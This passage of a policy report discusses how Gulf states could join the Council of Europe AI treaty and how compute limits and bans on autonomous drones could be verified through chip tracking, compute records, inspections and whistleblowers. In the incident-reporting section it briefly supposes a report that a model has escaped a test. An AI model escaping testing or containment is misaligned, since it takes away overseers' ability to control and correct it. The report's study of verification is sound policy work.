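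The biggest gap is armed groups such as the Houthis, who control much of Yemen and have attacked Saudi Arabia but can't join an accord between states. In their December 2025 communiqué, the GCC's leaders praised Yemeni forces for seizing 750 tons of arms on their way from Iran to the Houthis and a boat carrying drone equipment. Software is much harder to intercept than such shipments. The clause would therefore also have to forbid its parties to supply people-hunting drones, or the software for them, to anyone who hasn't accepted the same limit.

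## Binding force and verification

Nearly all the accords on AI so far are voluntary. The main treaty with duties about AI itself is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The treaty is not yet in force and no Gulf state has signed it. It provides for no inspectors, so its members would have trouble checking whether the others were complying.

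### What the treaty adds

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties have to adopt or maintain measures on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, much the same principles as UNESCO's. The treaty's main additions are its rules on remedies and oversight. If software in a benefits office wrongly ranked a family's urgent claim near the bottom, a state that had joined should ensure that the family had enough information to contest the decision and an authority to complain to. The office should have documented the risks and, where appropriate, tested the system before using it. The state would also need an independent body to oversee compliance. A member government that did none of this would breach international law, whereas one that ignored the Gulf's ethics manual would not.

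The treaty gives parties a lot of discretion in how they meet their duties. Parties must assess whether some uses of AI need a ban, but the treaty doesn't ban any. Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Parties report to a joint conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The treaty gives no court jurisdiction over disputes, so parties settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Any party can leave at three to four months' notice.

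"Matters relating to national defence" fall outside the treaty, so it would not apply to targeting software or an automatic missile battery. Parties also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect human rights law. An interior ministry could try to use that exemption for a city's face-recognition cameras. Research on systems that are not yet in use, such as a frontier model still in the laboratory, is mostly exempt too.

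By 23 October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least four states still have to ratify, three of them members. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

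### How a Gulf state could join

The European Commission (2025) has described the treaty as open for accession by other non-member states, which makes joining sound easier than it is. States outside the Council of Europe could sign only if they had helped draft the text, and Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, lists none from the Gulf among them. A Gulf government would have to go through these steps:

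1. It waits until the treaty is in force, because the Council of Europe can't invite anyone before then.
2. It tells the Council of Europe that it would like to join.
3. The Council's Committee of Ministers consults the parties, all of which must consent.
4. The Committee votes on an invitation. This takes the two-thirds majority in the organisation's statute and the vote of every party that sits on the Committee.
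5. The government completes its own national procedure and decides how it will apply the treaty to companies.
6. It deposits its instrument of accession, and the treaty binds it three to four months later.

It would then have to set up the oversight body, write its first report and pay a share of the conference's costs.

The third step gives every party a veto. If Israel ratified first, Kuwait, which has no diplomatic relations with it, would need Israel's consent. The content could also be an obstacle for monarchies in which elected bodies have little power or don't exist, because parties have to protect "democratic institutions and processes" from misuse of AI.

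### Lessons from older treaties

An obligation is more useful if others can tell whether a state is meeting it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

| Arrangement | How members check | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors visit nuclear sites, and the agency's board can go to the UN Security Council | Iran's secret nuclear work, exposed in 2002 |
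| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear forces | Mutual inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections, and surprise ones that a state can't refuse | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology | Members exchange information, without inspections | Russia blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods |
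| Biological Weapons Convention | Members report on themselves | A large secret Soviet programme |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspections were vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements and that the lack of them undermined the biological one. This is plausible, but five cases can't prove it, because the treaties also differ in how much their members wanted the weapons. Inspectors did not discover either of the two big secret programmes. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear work, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons laboratories. This suggests that inspectors who visit only the sites a government declares need help from people who know about undeclared ones.

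The nuclear and chemical agencies can't punish anyone themselves, and Russia's vetoes in the Security Council protected Syria. Wassenaar's members, like the parties to the CCW, decide by consensus, so they can't expel Russia or update their lists without its consent. Members of the chemical treaty had never held a surprise inspection by 2025, which suggests that governments hesitate to use even a strong power. The nuclear and chemical agencies also help members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives states a reason to join and stay.

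Secrecy was a constant obstacle to verification. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' secrets and partly because a country could still have hidden banned work at undeclared sites. Both objections also apply to verifying agreements on AI.

### Why AI is harder to inspect

A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts built a detector that let inspectors tell the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. There is no such test for AI, because researchers' methods for working out what happens inside a model cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

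Even if inspectors establish that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, the developer could retrain it that night so that it stops refusing. Rebuilding a missile, by contrast, would require a factory and several months. The developer may also have another copy of the model on a drive that inspectors haven't seen, and deleting a thousand copies wouldn't show that none remain.

Civilian uses of AI make verification harder still. A data centre can train a weather model one month and a hacking model the next, and a rescue drone and an attack drone can use the same software to recognise people. Chemical plants can also serve both civilian and military purposes, but they leave residues that inspectors can sample. An American government commission, quoted in Lawfare, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

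Most verification proposals focus on the chips that train large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the reasons: large training runs take place in physical buildings and use a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of operations used in training is a rough but measurable guide to what a model can do. Very few companies make these chips or the machines needed to produce them.

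### Five proposed checks

Records of computing use would show how a data centre's chips have been used. A centre with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days. Suppose its records list 22,000 jobs of 1,000 chip-hours each and show the chips idle for the other 2 million. A forbidden training run of 7 million chip-hours would exceed the idle time by 5 million, so the operator would have to disguise part of the run as at least 5,000 of the listed jobs. Inspectors who picked 20 jobs at random and ran them again would have a 99% chance of including a false one, and the reruns would use less than 0.1% of the centre's capacity.

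The reruns require the operator's code and data, so they would need computers that both sides trusted not to leak either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such computers among the things that states still have to build. Inspectors could also record the data that passes through a cluster as raw evidence of what the chips did, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. Neither method would work on a data centre that the inspectors didn't know existed.

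Chip tracking would help with verification. A registry would record each chip's movements from the factory onward, and the chip would later confirm its rough location by answering timed signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Riyadh within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in Iran or China. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million to set up and run such a system for several years. But tracking doesn't show what a chip is used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Many chips are also already in use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and around a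 million may remain unaccounted for even after more work.

With today's technology, on-site inspectors can count chips, install cameras and compare power meter readings with the declared work. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also require operators to switch off any chips if inspectors couldn't be sure what they were doing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes surprise visits to suspicious data centres, modelled on the chemical weapons treaty.

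Inspectors must first find a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These figures come from one small study and assume no active concealment, which might allow even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips to escape detection. The method may also work less well in Gulf cities, where district cooling plants put big cooling towers on small buildings. A violator could also avoid detection by linking several small sites over the internet. Companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, which is small by current standards.

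Incident reports and whistleblowers could reveal what machines miss. If a government reports that a model has escaped a test, other states learn that the model exists and that its safeguards failed. But the report comes after the event, and the government with the most to hide is the least likely to send it. Whistleblowers can speak earlier, and Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A foreign engineer in the Gulf whose residence permit depended on an employer would take a large risk by speaking, and might need an offer of asylum.

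Logs of weapon use would record what a drone's sensors detected, which target it attacked, and who approved the attack and when. To make later changes detectable, the army could send a neutral body a short code computed from each log within an hour of the attack. The code would not reveal the footage, but an altered log would no longer match it. If journalists counted 30 strikes and the neutral body had received 26 codes, inspectors could ask about the other four. However, a log can't show whether the officer who pressed "approve" had looked at the target. Many attack drones also destroy themselves, so they would have to transmit the log before impact. Jamming, which is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can attack without a radio link, could block that transmission.

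Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods for checking compliance and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. These meters might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If governments agreed on a limit within a year, as Guterres wants, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors and informants at first.

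### A training limit and a drone ban

States could promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations until independent testers have approved it. In the four proposals with fixed ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. States could also promise to ban weapons that attack people without human approval. Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained in August that the Geneva experts' text had not addressed such weapons.

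| Check | Training limit | Ban on weapons that attack people unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Computing records | Main evidence at known sites | Little use, because the drone's own processor picks the target |
| Chip tracking | Shows who has enough chips | Misses the cheap chips in drones |
| Inspections | Can find undeclared chips | Show what a drone can do, but not how its crew will use it |
| Incident reports and whistleblowers | May reveal a hidden training run | May reveal an order to skip approval |
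| Logs of weapon use | No use | Main evidence that a person approved each attack |

To enforce the training limit, inspectors have to catch a forbidden run before it ends, because afterwards the developer can copy the model to any number of places. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 10,000 H100 chips about a month, if they work at 40% of their top speed. Satellites can find sites of roughly that size, so inspectors can just about check compliance today. If better methods made training ten times more efficient, the limit would have to fall to 10²⁴ to stop the same model. A developer could then break it in a month with 1,000 chips, at a site that could look like a supermarket in satellite images. A developer might also stay below the limit by building on an existing model or by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

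The drone ban is different because a state can break it without a large data centre. An army could own 5,000 drones that can attack people by themselves and never use them that way, or it could change the setting on all of them in one night. Inspectors who visited the depot before and after would see the same drones. The breach happens in the attack, so most of the evidence comes later, from logs, wreckage and soldiers' accounts. Inspecting the design could still help in one case, because a drone that searches for people but has no data link gives nobody a chance to approve the target it finds.

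A state would learn little about its neighbour's drones from even a very good system for monitoring chips. If the Gulf states joined agreements on both chips and drones, they would need a separate kind of check for each, and checking drones would require armed forces to preserve records they usually keep secret.

### Do promises that nobody checks change behaviour?

A government's promise to limit military AI could plausibly restrain most officials most of the time. Armies write training manuals and contracts to fit the rules their governments accept, and lawyers and engineers can cite those rules when they object to an order. A government that cheats also has to hide what it is doing, which is expensive.

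The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspections, so it is a good test of whether a promise alone can restrain a government that badly wants the weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments entrusted with administering it. The Soviet Union nonetheless set up Biopreparat in 1973, a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. The programme produced large stocks of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned how large it was only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

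As far as anyone knows, most other members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never built biological weapons. This is weak evidence that the treaty works, because most of them had no programme to give up, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969, before the treaty existed. A better argument for the treaty is that Soviet leaders hid Biopreparat, their biological weapons programme, instead of defending it, so they couldn't openly threaten anyone with its weapons. But the secrecy also fed distrust. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, during a Soviet visit to former American weapons sites that the governments had arranged separately from the treaty. Regular inspections might have removed that suspicion years earlier.

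A Gulf ban on drones that attack people would probably hold without checks among states that have little use for them. It would be least reliable for a government that expected to need such drones in its next war. Cheating would also be easier to hide than it was for the Soviet Union, whose biological weapons program, Biopreparat, stayed secret for 16 years although tens of thousands of people worked there. Adapting a drone's software so that the drone attacks people by itself might take a team of ten.
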